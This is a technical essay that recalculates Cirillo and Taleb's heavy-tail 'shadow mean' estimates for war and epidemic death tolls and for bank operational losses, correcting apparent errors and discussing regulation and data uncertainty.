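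### The published figures

For wars with more than 145,000 rescaled deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimate a shadow mean of 36.9 million, which is 2.08 times the sample mean of 17.7 million. They repeat the comparison at six thresholds from 50,000 to 1 million deaths and report ratios from 1.85 to 2.88. The ratio is highest at the lowest threshold, and they conclude that the sample mean is most misleading when it includes smaller wars.

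For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb report a shadow mean of 20.1 million and a sample mean of 13.9 million. They combine the shadow mean with the average of the smaller epidemics and get a mean of 7 million deaths for the whole list, compared with a plain average of 4.9 million.

The easiest check is to divide each printed shadow mean by its sample mean. Five of the six published war ratios are correct. At the threshold of 1 million, the printed shadow mean of 65.5 million and sample mean of 39.5 million give a ratio of 1.66, not the published 1.85, so at least one of the three numbers must be a misprint.

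### A rounded exponent in the war estimate

The next check is to put the printed parameters into the formula. If the result differs from the published one, it can help to repeat the calculation with likely mistakes, such as a rounded input or a parameter from the wrong row of a table. One match could be a coincidence, so a proposed explanation should reproduce several published figures.

For wars, xi is 1.5915, so alpha is 0.628. Rounding alpha to 0.6 raises the shadow mean from 30.5 million to 36.9 million. The result matches the published mean of 36.885 million to the last printed digit if sigma is 497,436, the value fitted to the rescaled tolls before the log transformation, rather than 496,668, the value fitted after it. These two inputs also reproduce the published means for thresholds of 50,000 and 100,000, and the 40.384 million that Cirillo and Taleb give for an upper bound of 9 billion.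 Because all four means match exactly, rounding almost certainly caused the discrepancy.

Rounding alpha to 0.6 changes it by less than 5 per cent but raises the mean by 21 per cent. The rounded value is well within one standard error (0.05) of the fitted value, so 36.9 million is a plausible average for large wars, although the best fit implies a lower one.

### Lower thresholds with the same scale

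The published shadow means for the three lowest thresholds are 36.790, 36.840 and 36.885 million. They differ by 50,000 and 45,000, exactly as the thresholds do. The calculation therefore changed the threshold L but kept the same sigma. Sigma should fall with the threshold, from 496,668 at a threshold of 145,000 to about 345,000 at 50,000.

The error is also visible without the formula. Lowering the threshold adds smaller wars, which must reduce the average. The sample mean falls from 17.7 million to 12.8 million, but the published shadow mean hardly changes, so the ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean rises to 2.88. Cirillo and Taleb's standard deviations change from 244 million to 308 million over the same three thresholds, so they must have calculated them differently from the means.

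The next table shows the shadow mean at each threshold, recalculated from the single fit at 145,000 with unrounded alpha and adjusted sigma. Averages are in millions of rescaled deaths.

| Threshold | Sample mean | Published shadow mean | Published ratio | Recalculated shadow mean | Recalculated ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 12.8 | 36.8 | 2.88 | 24.3 | 1.91 |
| 100,000 | 15.2 | 36.8 | 2.43 | 27.7 | 1.83 |
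| 145,000 | 17.7 | 36.9 | 2.08 | 30.5 | 1.72 |
| 300,000 | 22.6 | 44.1 | 1.95 | 39.3 | 1.74 |
| 500,000 | 28.8 | 56.5 | 1.96 | 49.1 | 1.70 |
| 1 million | 39.5 | 65.5 | 1.85 | 69.4 | 1.76 |

The recalculated ratio stays between 1.7 and 1.9, which gives little sign that the sample mean is much more misleading at low thresholds. The published means for the three highest thresholds can't be reproduced from the fit at 145,000, with or without rounding. Cirillo and Taleb may have refitted the tail at each of these thresholds, but they report no parameters for any such fits.

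The first two recalculated rows extend the fit below the threshold at which Cirillo and Taleb estimated it. They consider the fit satisfactory down to 50,000 deaths, but the average above that threshold can also be estimated without relying on this. The sample means of 12.8 and 17.7 million are compatible only if about 72 per cent of the wars above 50,000 deaths are also above 145,000. If those wars average 30.5 million deaths and the rest about 0.1 million, the overall average is 22.0 million. This is 1.72 times the sample mean, the same ratio as at 145,000.

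For tolls that are not rescaled, Cirillo and Taleb say only that the shadow mean is between 1.6 and 7.5 times the sample mean. Their parameters for wars with more than 25,000 recorded deaths give a shadow mean of about 7.7 million, roughly 4.2 times the sample mean of about 1.8 million. This ratio is higher than for rescaled tolls because more of the shadow mean comes from tolls larger than any recorded. The largest recorded toll, 73 million, is only 1 per cent of the upper bound, while the largest rescaled toll is 19 per cent of it.

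### Earlier and later versions of the war claim

The claimed ratio of the true mean to the sample mean for wars has changed several times. In the first version of *On the tail risk of violent conflict and its underestimation*, from March 2015, Cirillo and Taleb wrote that the true mean was "at least three times" the sample mean. They used thresholds from 10,000 to 500,000 deaths and an alpha of about 0.53, and obtained ratios from 3.31 to 3.79.

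Unlike the revised version, the first version lists a separate scale for each threshold. The scale for 25,000 deaths is 899,953, probably a misprint for 89,953. The printed value is almost ten times the scales for the neighbouring thresholds and would give a mean of more than 110 million instead of the published 36.2 million. With 89,953 instead, the listed scales and an alpha of 0.53 reproduce all six published means to within about 12 per cent.

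Even so, other results in the first version don't support "at least three times". Its generalized Pareto fit for wars above 50,000 deaths, with an xi of 1.87, gives a mean of about 30 million, which is 2.7 times the sample mean of 11.2 million. For the 10,000 threshold, Cirillo and Taleb also calculated the mean with hard truncation and got 18.8 million, about twice the sample mean. The factor of three therefore depended on which fit they used and how they bounded the tail.

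In the revised version, alpha is higher, at 0.63, which lowers the shadow mean. The sample means are also somewhat higher. At the threshold of 100,000, the sample mean rose from 13.4 million to 15.2 million. Both changes reduce the ratio of the shadow mean to the sample mean. In that version's introduction, Cirillo and Taleb claim only that the shadow mean is at least 1.5 times the sample mean.

In the abstract of the 2016 journal version, Cirillo and Taleb give no factor and describe the true tail mean as "considerably larger" than the sample mean "for large thresholds". This claim is more careful, and it no longer suggests that the problem is worst at low thresholds.

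Taleb's 2020 book reprints the first version with its older figures, including the table and the phrase "at least three times". Another chapter, a reply to the economist Michael Spagat, says that past violence underestimates the true average "by at least half", which would make the true average at least double the sample mean. The recalculated ratio of 1.7 at the main threshold supports the claim that the true average is at least 1.5 times the sample mean, but not the claims that it is at least two or three times as large.

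### A share counted twice in the epidemic estimate

The epidemic fit has a xi of 1.62 and a sigma of 1,174,700 above a threshold of 200,000 deaths. Cirillo and Taleb set the upper bound at 7.7 billion.

1. Alpha is 1/1.62, or 0.6173.
2. Alpha × sigma is about 725,000, and dividing by H gives an s of 0.0000942.
3. s^alpha is 0.003272, and Γ(1 − alpha, s) is 2.246.
4. Multiplying these two numbers by H gives 56.6 million, and adding L gives 56.8 million.

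The average epidemic above the threshold would therefore kill about 57 million people, roughly four times the sample mean and nearly three times the published shadow mean.

The published figure appears to come from using a different scale. Of the 72 epidemics, 25 have at least 200,000 deaths, a share of 34.7 per cent. To describe the whole list, and not just these 25, Cirillo and Taleb multiply the fitted tail by this share:

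P(Z > z) = 0.347 × (1 + xi × (z − L) / sigma)^(−1/xi).

They then rewrite the right-hand side as a single generalized Pareto tail, without the factor of 0.347 in front. The new tail has the same xi but a smaller scale, sigma × 0.347^xi, or about 212,000, and a different starting point, about −394,000 deaths. A death toll can't be negative, but the formula is only meant to apply above 200,000 deaths, where the old and new expressions agree exactly.

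The smaller scale is correct only when used with the new starting point. Combining it with the original threshold of 200,000 in the formula for the mean gives 20.2 million. If H is 7.643 billion, the current world population in Cirillo and Taleb's data table, the result is 20.1 million, which matches the published shadow mean.

The smaller scale, 212,000, does not fit the recorded tolls of epidemics above 200,000 deaths. With that scale, half of these epidemics should have killed fewer than about 470,000 people, but only 4 of the 25 did. The original scale fits the middle of the tail well.

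The overall average of 7 million repeats the mistake. The 47 smaller epidemics killed about 43,000 people each on average, so weighting the two groups by their shares gives

0.347 × 20.1 million + 0.653 × 0.043 million = 7.0 million.

But the smaller scale already includes the 34.7 per cent share, so this calculation applies it twice. Applying it once, to the recalculated mean of 56.8 million, gives an overall average of 19.7 million. The published 20.1 million is close to this, so it is a reasonable estimate of the average for all epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths, but not for those with more than 200,000.

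Corral's simulated mean of 25.7 million for epidemics above 200,000 deaths is lower than the recalculated 57 million because it uses a smaller sigma, so it doesn't support the published figure over the recalculated one. Corral used the same alpha and log transformation, but with a simple Pareto tail, in which sigma has to equal xi × L, or 324,000. Cirillo and Taleb's fitted sigma is more than three times as large.

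### What the corrections change

| Events | Sample mean | Published shadow mean | Recalculated shadow mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars above 145,000 rescaled deaths | 17.7 million | 36.9 million | 30.5 million |
| Epidemics above 200,000 deaths | 13.9 million | 20.1 million | 57 million |
| All 72 epidemics | 4.9 million | 7 million | 20 million |

Cirillo and Taleb's main conclusion still holds, since both fits imply averages above the sample means. But recalculation changes the ratio of the implied average to the sample mean from 2.1 to 1.7 for wars, and from 1.5 to about 4 for epidemics. The sample mean now appears more misleading for epidemics than for wars, the reverse of what the published ratios suggest.

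The corrected averages still depend on the bound and on how the tail ends. For epidemics, lowering H to a fifth of the world population and using hard truncation reduces the average above the threshold from 57 million to about 20 million, which is still above the sample mean. The same two changes lower the war average below its sample mean, so the epidemic result is less sensitive to them, although its xi is far less certain.

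## Applying the method to bank losses

Operational risk is the risk that a bank loses money because its processes, staff or systems fail, or because of events outside the bank. The Basel Committee's definition includes legal risk but excludes damage to reputation and failed business strategies. The examples in Cirillo and Taleb's paper on the subject include Société Générale's $6 billion loss to fraudulent trading, Merrill Lynch's $250 million settlement of a gender-discrimination case, and a failed systems integration that cost Bank of America $225 million.

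Bank losses are easier to study than wars or epidemics because there are far more of them and banks keep accounts. The upper bound also has a clearer meaning, since a bank cannot lose more than it is worth.

### Moscadelli's eight business lines

In *The Modelling of Operational Risk*, Moscadelli pooled the 89 banks' losses and found that the generalized Pareto distribution described the tails well. Xi was above 1 in six of the eight business lines: corporate finance, trading and sales, retail banking, commercial banking, payment and settlement, and agency services. It was highest in commercial banking, at 1.39, and below 1 only in retail brokerage (0.98) and asset management (0.85).

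An estimate of xi slightly above 1 is weak evidence of an infinite mean. Cirillo and Taleb write that xi is significantly above 1 for three lines (corporate finance, trading and sales, and payment and settlement), while Chen, Embrechts and Wang (2024), in *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models*, count only two significant cases among the eight lines. The large-sample standard errors support neither count for these three lines. Corporate finance has an xi of 1.19, with a standard error of about 0.34 because only 42 losses exceed the threshold. Payment and settlement has an xi of 1.23 with an error of 0.16. Only trading and sales, at 1.17 with an error of 0.10, passes even a one-sided test at the 95 per cent level. Taken line by line, this evidence is much weaker than the evidence for wars.

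Pooling also assumes that losses at small and large banks follow the same tail distribution. Pooling gives each business line enough data to fit, but the fitted tail describes an average of 89 banks and may not describe any one of them.

### A loss larger than the bank

Banks often measure risk by value-at-risk, a quantile of their losses. The 99 per cent value-at-risk is the amount that only one loss in a hundred exceeds. If k of n recorded losses exceed the threshold L, the fitted tail gives, for a level p,

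value-at-risk = L + (sigma / xi) × ((n × (1 − p) / k)^(−xi) − 1).

For trading and sales, the threshold is 193,000 euros, sigma is 254,000 euros, and 512 of 5,132 losses exceed the threshold. The 99 per cent value-at-risk is then about 3.2 million euros. This figure is for a single loss, whereas a bank's capital has to cover all the losses in a year.

Value-at-risk is finite however heavy the tail, but it doesn't measure how large the losses beyond it are. Expected shortfall measures their average size, but it is infinite when xi is above 1 and losses have no upper bound. In an infinite-mean model, a single loss can wipe out a bank's capital and even exceed the value of the whole bank, which Nešlehová and colleagues called the "one loss causes ruin" problem. If losses in one business line have an infinite mean, so do the bank's total losses, however losses in the other seven are distributed.

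Moscadelli avoided the problem by using median shortfall, the amount that half of the losses beyond the value-at-risk exceed. For a level v above the threshold,

median shortfall = v + ((sigma + xi × (v − L)) / xi) × (2^xi − 1).

Median shortfall, the median of the worst 1 per cent of losses, is always finite. But it equals the 99.5 per cent value-at-risk, so it has the same weakness as value-at-risk. It would not change if the largest 0.5 per cent of losses all became ten times larger.

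The median shortfalls that Cirillo and Taleb quote from Moscadelli do not quite match the results of this formula. For trading and sales, they quote 8.0 million euros, but the formula gives 7.2 million with the printed parameters. The gap is wider at the 99.9 per cent level, where they quote 70.6 million and the formula gives about 107 million.

### Using the value of the bank as the bound

Cirillo and Taleb had no loss data of their own, so they took Moscadelli's parameters as if he had fitted them to the unbounded variable, Z. They set H at 100 billion, the capitalisation of a large international bank. The table shows the results at the 99 per cent level in millions of euros. The last column gives the expected shortfall calculated from the same parameters.

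| Business line | xi | Value-at-risk | Median shortfall, as quoted | Expected shortfall, published | Expected shortfall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate finance | 1.19 | 9.7 | 19.0 | 191.2 | 200.4 |
| Trading and sales | 1.17 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 70.2 | 73.8 |
| Payment and settlement | 1.23 | 1.5 | 3.9 | 51.3 | 52.4 |
| Asset management | 0.85 | 2.4 | 4.3 | 12.8 | 14.2 |

The bound hardly affects value-at-risk, but the published expected shortfall for trading and sales is almost nine times the median shortfall (70.175 million against 7.998 million). Cirillo and Taleb present this as a strength of their method, which gives weight to extreme losses absent from the data.

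The comparison sets a mean against a median, and in a heavy tail the mean is always much larger. Asset management, for example, has a finite mean even without a bound, and its unbounded expected shortfall of 16.8 million is already about four times its median shortfall. The large ratios therefore reflect the difference between the two measures and do not show that Moscadelli underestimated the tail.

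Most of the expected shortfall is also extrapolated. In the trading and sales fit, about two thirds of the 73.8 million euros comes from single losses above 1 billion. Only about one trading loss in 13,600 would be that large, so the fit predicts fewer than one among the 5,132 in the data. But in 2008, six years after the Basel Committee gathered Moscadelli's data, Société Générale announced a trading loss of about 5 billion euros. Under the fit, about one trading loss in 54,000 would exceed 5 billion.

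Cirillo and Taleb tested the effect of halving the bound H. For corporate finance, the value-at-risk fell by about 500 euros, while the expected shortfall fell by 13 per cent, from 191.2 million to 166.0 million. They conclude that only a change in the order of magnitude of H would matter. To choose that order of magnitude, a bank must first decide whose losses it is measuring, because its total assets are often ten or more times its market value, and a large enough loss would fall on its creditors as well as its shareholders. With H at 1 trillion, the expected shortfall for trading and sales would be about 111 million. With H at 10 billion, for a bank of that market value, it would be about 47 million.

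The log transformation is easier to defend for banks than for wars. Corral objected that it concentrates probability just below the bound. But when a fraud or court judgment exceeds what a bank is worth, the bank loses everything it has, so one would expect losses to cluster at the bound. Cirillo and Taleb make the same argument, but strictly it supports capping losses at the bound, which gives about 80 million for trading and sales, 9 per cent more than the log transformation.

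### Asset management step by step

The asset management example shows the bound's effect when the mean is finite without it. Moscadelli's fit has an xi of 0.85, a sigma of 314,000 euros and a threshold of 235,000 euros. Of the 1,109 losses, 107 exceed the threshold. The steps below use thousands of euros, so H is 100 million in those units.

1. The 99 per cent value-at-risk is 2,402, which is 2,167 above the threshold.
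2. Raising the threshold to that level raises sigma to 314 + 0.85 × 2,167, or about 2,156.
3. Without a bound, the mean excess is 2,156 / (1 − 0.85), or about 14,375. Adding 2,402 gives an expected shortfall of about 16,775.
4. With the bound, r is 2,156 / (0.85 × 100 million), or about 0.0000254. The formula then gives a mean excess of about 11,850 and an expected shortfall of about 14,250.

The bound lowers the result by 15 per cent, even though only a tiny fraction of losses would come near 100 billion euros. With xi at 0.85, the mean exists but depends noticeably on the far end of the tail. Cirillo and Taleb note that for much lighter tails, with xi below about 0.33, their method and the standard one give nearly the same answer.

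Cirillo and Taleb's figure for asset management is 12,810, about 10 per cent below the recalculated one. The likely cause is an error similar to the one in the epidemic paper. Rewriting the fitted tail to describe all 1,109 losses already lowers its starting point by 319, but their expected shortfall formula subtracts 319 again, from the value-at-risk. Subtracting it twice gives 12,811.

The same mistake reproduces the published figures for corporate finance and for trading and sales to within about 0.02 per cent. The figure for payment and settlement falls between the correct result and the one with the double shift, so something else must have affected it. The error for these three lines is 5 per cent or less, far smaller than the uncertainty from xi or H.

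### How much the simulation test proves

In Cirillo and Taleb's test on 1,000 simulated losses, the close match between the shadow mean and the true mean of 5,940 was partly luck. One sample cannot show how large the error usually is, so they repeated the test on 1,000 samples.

In the paper's histograms, the sample means range from near zero to about 80,000, while the shadow means all lie roughly between 5,000 and 7,000. That range of shadow means is too narrow for the paper's own standard error of 0.07 for xi. Raising xi from its true value of 1.25 by one standard error, with sigma unchanged, lifts the shadow mean from 6,880 to about 10,000. Allowing for errors in both parameters, and for the tendency of a high xi to come with a low sigma, about 95 per cent of the shadow means should lie between 3,400 and 13,800.

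That is still a clear improvement on the plain average, which is usually much too low. About nine in ten shadow means would be within a factor of two of the true mean.

The test was also easy, because Cirillo and Taleb gave the method the correct bound and the simulated losses followed a power law from the smallest to the largest. A bank cannot be sure that its bound is correct or that its losses follow a power law over their whole range.

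### When spreading losses makes them worse

Banks and insurers normally reduce risk by spreading it over many independent losses. With an infinite mean, spreading has the opposite effect. Take two independent Pareto losses with a minimum of 1 and an alpha of 0.5. One loss exceeds x with probability 1/√x, while the average of the two exceeds x with probability

√(2x − 1) / x.

The probability of exceeding x = 100 is 10 per cent for a single loss and 14.1 per cent for the average of two. Someone who swaps one whole loss for a half share in each of two is therefore more likely to lose over 100, and the same holds at every other level above 1.

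Mathematicians proved this case in 2002, according to *Diversification and Stochastic Dominance* (2025), and have since extended it considerably. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared portfolios that are all diversified to some degree in *Diversification for infinite-mean Pareto models without risk aversion*. They proved that, for independent Pareto losses with the same alpha, at or below 1, moving any portfolio closer to equal shares raises the chance that its loss exceeds any given level. The result requires no assumption about attitudes to risk, since anyone who prefers a smaller loss will prefer the less diversified portfolio.

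Independence is a strong assumption for bank losses, because a recession or a pandemic can hit many banks at once. Miao and colleagues model such shared shocks by multiplying each bank's individual loss factor by a factor common to all. They identify the class of common factors for which spreading losses never lowers the risk, whatever the individual factors are. This class includes the Pareto distributions with alpha at or below 1, and every distribution in it has an infinite mean.

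A bank that adds up the value-at-risk of its business lines can understate its total risk, even though the sum seems to assume that every line has a terrible year at once. Chen and Wang explain that with alpha below 1 and a high enough level, the value-at-risk of the total exceeds the sum of the separate figures. For n independent lines with the same tail, the ratio approaches n^(xi − 1) as the level rises. Eight lines with the xi of trading and sales would have a combined value-at-risk about 1.42 times the sum.

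A bound limits these results but does not remove them. It makes the mean loss finite, and spreading independent losses with finite means cannot make the outcome worse at every level. But Chen and colleagues prove in their paper on risk exchange that if each loss is capped at H and n parties share the losses equally, spreading still raises the chance of exceeding any level up to H/n.

Suppose the two losses in the example each have a cap of 10,000. Sharing them still raises the chance of losing more than 100 from 10 to 14.1 per cent, and of losing more than 5,000 from 1.4 to 2 per cent. But the chance of losing the full 10,000 falls from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, because both losses would have to reach the cap. The average loss stays the same. Sharing therefore hurts a bank that would fail after losing 100, but helps one that can survive any loss below the cap.

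Chen and colleagues also studied a market in which each party starts with one infinite-mean loss. In equilibrium, the parties may swap whole losses but never share them. Both sides can still gain if a party with a loss passes some of it to an outsider who has none and can tolerate more risk.

### Why regulators dropped banks' own models

When Moscadelli wrote, the Basel Committee was preparing rules that would let banks choose among three ways of calculating capital for operational risk. The most elaborate, the Advanced Measurement Approaches, let them use their own models. In 2011 the Committee issued guidelines for these models and expected banks' methods to converge over time, according to a summary on RegAlert, a website that tracks financial rules.

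By 2016 the Committee planned to abolish the Advanced Measurement Approaches but keep banks' loss data as an input to a standardised formula. Moscadelli (2016) described the plan in a talk to Italian bankers, *I rischi operativi tra Pillar 1 e Stress Test*. The Committee published the final version in December 2017. It said it made the change because capital had not covered some banks' operational losses in the financial crisis, and because losses from misconduct and poor controls had proved difficult to model.

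The formula starts with a charge, B, that rises with the bank's income and volume of business. It multiplies this charge by

ln(e − 1 + (C / B)^0.8),

where e is about 2.718 and C is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational loss over the past ten years. If C equals B, the multiplier is 1. National regulators may also fix it at 1, which takes a bank's own losses out of the calculation.

The formula uses no tail exponent or upper bound, so two banks with the same accounts and loss history get the same result. But it relies on a sample mean from only ten years. Take a bank with B and C both at 1 billion euros. Another loss of 1 billion would raise its average yearly loss by 100 million and raise C to 2.5 billion. The multiplier would rise to 1.33, then fall back once the loss was more than ten years old, although the bank's risk might not have changed at either point. The logarithm and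 the power of 0.8 moderate the effect of a single loss, but also make the charge less responsive to real differences in risk.

The United States has been slow to adopt the 2017 standard. On 19 March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies proposed rules to implement it (Sullivan & Cromwell, *Bank Regulatory Capital*, 2026). The proposal would stop the largest banks from using internal models for operational risk. The agencies' aims include greater consistency and a simpler design (RegAlert, *Regulatory Capital Rule*, 2026). They took comments until 18 June, and the final rules are to take effect two calendar quarters after adoption (Fox Rothschild, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*, 2026).

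According to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), the new proposal would also lower the charge for activities with a record of low operational risk, such as investment management. This is consistent with Moscadelli's data from more than twenty years earlier, in which asset management had the lightest tail of the eight business lines.

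## Carrying errors in the data into the estimate

The recalculated averages, 30.5 million deaths per large war and 57 million per large epidemic, are calculated as if every recorded toll were exact. Cirillo and Taleb knew that the tolls were unreliable, so in both papers they altered the data, refitted the tail and checked whether xi stayed above 1. It almost always did. But the average can change a great deal even if xi stays above 1, and these tests would not detect some kinds of error.

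### Removing, resampling and altering events

For wars, Cirillo and Taleb created 100,000 samples by randomly removing up to 10 per cent of the conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths. In more than 99 per cent of the samples, xi was well above 1. It fell below 1 only when most of the removed conflicts were among the very largest, such as the world wars. They also drew 100,000 bootstrap samples from the record, with replacement, and got much the same result. Replacing the death tolls of the largest wars with other published estimates changed only the later decimals of xi. They conclude that their results would hold even if a third of the data were missing.

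Cirillo and Taleb made 10,000 copies of their list of 72 epidemics and varied each death toll independently by up to 20 per cent in either direction. Xi was above 1 in every copy, with a mean of 1.62 and a standard deviation of 0.10. In another 10,000 copies they removed between one and seven epidemics at random, and the fits still implied an infinite mean.

Random removal is a mild test. Dropping a tenth of a sample at random typically moves an estimate by about a third of its standard error. For wars, that is a shift of about 0.04 in xi, which would have to fall by 0.5 to reach 1. In the epidemic test, the Black Death remains in nine out of ten samples even when seven epidemics are removed. Real gaps are also not random, because most missing events are probably small or ancient.

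The bootstrap is a more demanding test because it simulates the chance variation between records of the same length. But no bootstrap sample can contain a war worse than the worst on record, and wars worse than that account for 63 per cent of the shadow mean.

The swapped tolls do show an advantage of fitting the tail. The fit depends mainly on the logarithms of the tolls, so no single toll has much influence. Halving the toll of the Three Kingdoms wars would lower the sample mean of the large wars by about 12 per cent, but the shadow mean by just over 1 per cent.

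The average also depends on the value of xi, not only on whether it exceeds 1. In the epidemic test, the range within one standard deviation of the estimated xi is 1.52 to 1.72. Over that range, with sigma unchanged, the average epidemic above the threshold kills between 45 and 70 million people.

Cirillo and Taleb's 20 per cent margin is also narrow for ancient plagues. In *Gaza* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research estimated that 78,318 people were killed in Gaza between October 2023 and the end of 2024, with a range from 10 per cent below to 12 per cent above. The margin for ancient plagues is less than twice as wide. Cirillo and Taleb's list gives ranges of 45 per cent either side of the midpoint for the Black Death, 60 per cent for the Plague of Justinian and 71 per cent for the Spanish flu. It gives only a single figure for more than half of the 25 largest epidemics.

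### Why random errors barely move the exponent

A wider margin would probably not have changed the result much, because random errors leave the tail exponent alone. Suppose the true toll X follows a Pareto distribution, and the recorded toll is X multiplied by an error E that is independent of X. The recorded toll exceeds a high level x whenever X exceeds x/E, so

P(X × E > x) = average of (L × E / x)^alpha = (average of E^alpha) × (L/x)^alpha.

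The error changes the constant in front of the power of x but not the exponent. Breiman's lemma extends this result to any power-law tail. According to *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017), it is enough for E to have a finite moment of some order slightly above alpha. Almost any error distribution meets this condition when alpha is near 0.6.

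The constant hardly changes either. If errors are spread evenly over 20 per cent either way, the chance of exceeding a high level falls by less than 0.2 per cent. If each toll were doubled or halved with equal probability, that chance would rise by about 9 per cent, and so would the shadow mean. The epidemic test therefore confirms a mathematical result and is weak evidence about the quality of the historical data.

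The lemma also does not protect against an error that all the tolls share. If every recorded war toll were twice the true one, xi would not change, but sigma would be twice its correct value. Correcting sigma would lower the average for the same wars from 30.5 million to about 20 million.

Qi (2026), in *Shape without scale*, proved a related result for road safety, where analysts estimate crash risk from near misses. They can recover the shape of the tail from badly distorted measurements, but not the rate of dangerous events. Qi constructed two cases with identical data in which the true rates differ by 78 per cent. Analysts cannot tell which case they are in without outside knowledge of how the measurements were distorted. Near misses differ from death tolls in many ways, but for both, a stable exponent is not evidence that the scale is right.

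Errors in the largest tolls may not be independent, since prominent estimates for the Black Death and the 1918 influenza both use the subtraction method that Gaddy and Gargiulo criticised. In *Moment Estimator-Based Extreme Quantile Estimation with Erroneous Observations*, Pere, Ilmonen and Viitasaari (2025) proved a limit that applies even when the pattern of errors is unknown. If none of the k largest observations is wrong by more than a small proportion h, the estimated xi shifts by at most an amount of the same order as h. For a power-law tail, this shift is negligible next to the sampling error if h is much smaller than 1/√k. The errors would have to be much less than 20 per cent for the 25 epidemics and much less than 5.5 per cent for the 330 wars, and few historical tolls are that accurate.

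### Errors that grow with the size of the event

Suppose historians exaggerate large tolls more than small ones, so that recorded tolls are proportional to true tolls raised to a power g greater than 1. A recorded toll then exceeds x when the true toll exceeds a multiple of x^(1/g), which happens with a probability proportional to x^(−alpha/g). The recorded tolls therefore have a tail exponent of alpha/g, and their xi is g times the true one.

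A survey of people who compile such data suggests a value for g. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program records deaths in organised violence from 1989 onwards. Vesco, Randahl and colleagues (2024), in *The underreported death toll of wars*, asked 13 of its coders how likely different true tolls were, given the recorded toll. For events with one recorded death, the coders thought the true toll was about twice as high, and for events with 100, about 30 per cent higher. Above about 23,000 deaths, they thought the records were slightly too high on average. In the fitted model, the most plausible true toll grows roughly as the recorded toll to the power of 0.933, which makes g about 1.07.

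Applying this to the war record is only an illustration, because Vesco and colleagues warn that their results do not carry over to other data sets. The illustration assumes that recorded and true tolls are equal at the threshold of 145,000 rescaled deaths.

1. The true xi is 0.933 × 1.5915, or about 1.485, and the true alpha is 0.673 instead of 0.628.
2. The recorded tail is too heavy by an amount that grows with size. The Three Kingdoms toll falls from 1.35 billion to about 730 million, and the Second World War's from 228 million to about 139 million.
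3. The average war above the threshold falls from 30.5 million to about 21 million.

Correcting for this seemingly slight distortion therefore lowers the average by nearly a third. The correction is probably too strong for the Second World War, since it gives 139 million rescaled deaths, or about 45 million before rescaling, which is below the record's low estimate of 48 million. For the Three Kingdoms, an overstatement by half or more is quite possible. If the largest tolls were instead too low, g would be below 1 and the correction would raise the average.

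Errors that grow with the age of an event have a similar effect if the oldest events are also the largest, as they tend to be in the rescaled war record. Exaggeration in ancient sources would inflate the largest events more than the rest and make the estimate of xi too high.

Deleting the largest tolls because they seem unreliable creates a bias of its own, since it discards the fact that very large events happened. The estimator in *Data-adaptive trimming of the Hill estimator and detection of outliers* (2018) corrects for this by leaving out the exact sizes of the top few events while still using the fact that they exceeded all the others.

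Deleting the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the Spanish flu lowers the Hill estimate of xi for the 25 largest epidemics from 2.53 to 2.05. Keeping them as epidemics of unknown size, each at least as large as HIV/AIDS at 30 million deaths, gives 2.74. This suggests that the heavy tail doesn't depend on the exact tolls of the three worst epidemics, and that Cirillo and Taleb's lowest values of xi, from samples without the largest wars, resulted partly from deleting those wars.

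### Putting the errors into the model

Another approach is to model the errors and estimate them together with the tail. *Estimating the number of casualties in the American Indian war* (Gillespie, 2017) does this for battles between 1776 and 1890. In its model, the true number of people killed, mortally wounded or captured in each battle follows a power law, larger battles are more likely to be recorded, and the recorded counts are subject to random error and rounding. The rounding is visible in the Native American data, where 126 battles have exactly five recorded casualties, compared with 69 for four and 51 for six.

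The records list 1,297 battles with Native American casualties, but Gillespie estimates that there were about 20,600. A battle with one Native American casualty had about a 1 per cent chance of being recorded, compared with 46 per cent for a battle with one United States casualty. The estimated total number of Native American casualties is about 60,000.

Unlike Cirillo and Taleb's removal tests, this method handles gaps that are not random. However, its results depend on the assumed distribution. When Gillespie replaced the power law with a lognormal, the median estimate of Native American casualties rose from 66,000 to about a million. Gillespie attributes the extreme results to prior assumptions that were perhaps unreasonable. For wars and epidemics over two thousand years, an analyst would also have to guess how an event's chance of being recorded varied between centuries and regions.

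### Why uncertainty about alpha raises the expected mean

Uncertainty about alpha affects the average even when the estimate of alpha is unbiased. In *Stochastic Tail Exponent For Asymmetric Power Laws*, Taleb (2016) treats alpha as a random variable. An unbounded Pareto distribution with L = 100 and an alpha of 1.5 has a mean of 300. If alpha is instead equally likely to be 1.3 or 1.7, its average is still 1.5, but the possible means are 433 and 243, which average 338, or 13 per cent more.

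This is because the mean is a convex function of alpha, so lowering alpha adds more to the mean than raising alpha by the same amount takes away. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least as large as the function's value at the average input.

For the bounded tail, Taleb derived a long expression for the curvature and checked numerically that it was positive for the war data. The approximate formula for the shadow mean gives a short proof for every alpha between 0 and 1. Its logarithm is

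ln(mean) ≈ alpha × ln(alpha) + alpha × ln(sigma / H) + ln(H) + ln Γ(1 − alpha).

With sigma and H fixed, the second term is linear in alpha and the third is constant, so neither has any curvature. The função alpha × ln(alpha) is convex because its second derivative, 1/alpha, is positive, and the logarithm of the gamma function is also convex. The logarithm of the mean is therefore convex, and so is the mean, because the exponential of a convex function is convex.

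The next table shows the size of the effect, with sigma held at its fitted value. Each row gives the means calculated with the other parameter one standard error above and below its fitted value, and how far the average of those two means exceeds the estimate from the fitted parameters.

| Events | Parameter varied | Range of the mean | Increase from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars | alpha, 0.63 ± 0.05 | 22 to 43 million | 6% |
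| Wars | xi, 1.59 ± 0.13 | 22 to 42 million | 4% |
| Epidemics | alpha, 0.62 ± 0.20 | 20 to 206 million | about 100% |
| Epidemics | xi, 1.62 ± 0.52 | 14 to 147 million | about 40% |

For wars the correction is small compared with the range, but for epidemics it is large and poorly determined, because it depends on whether the errors are symmetric in alpha or in xi. Both assumptions are reasonable, and 25 events are too few to tell which is better.

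Holding sigma fixed makes the ranges slightly too wide, because a high xi tends to come with a low sigma. If sigma moves with xi as large-sample theory predicts, the ranges from varying xi narrow to 22 to 40 million for wars and 16 to 133 million for epidemics.

### Do poor data mean greater danger?

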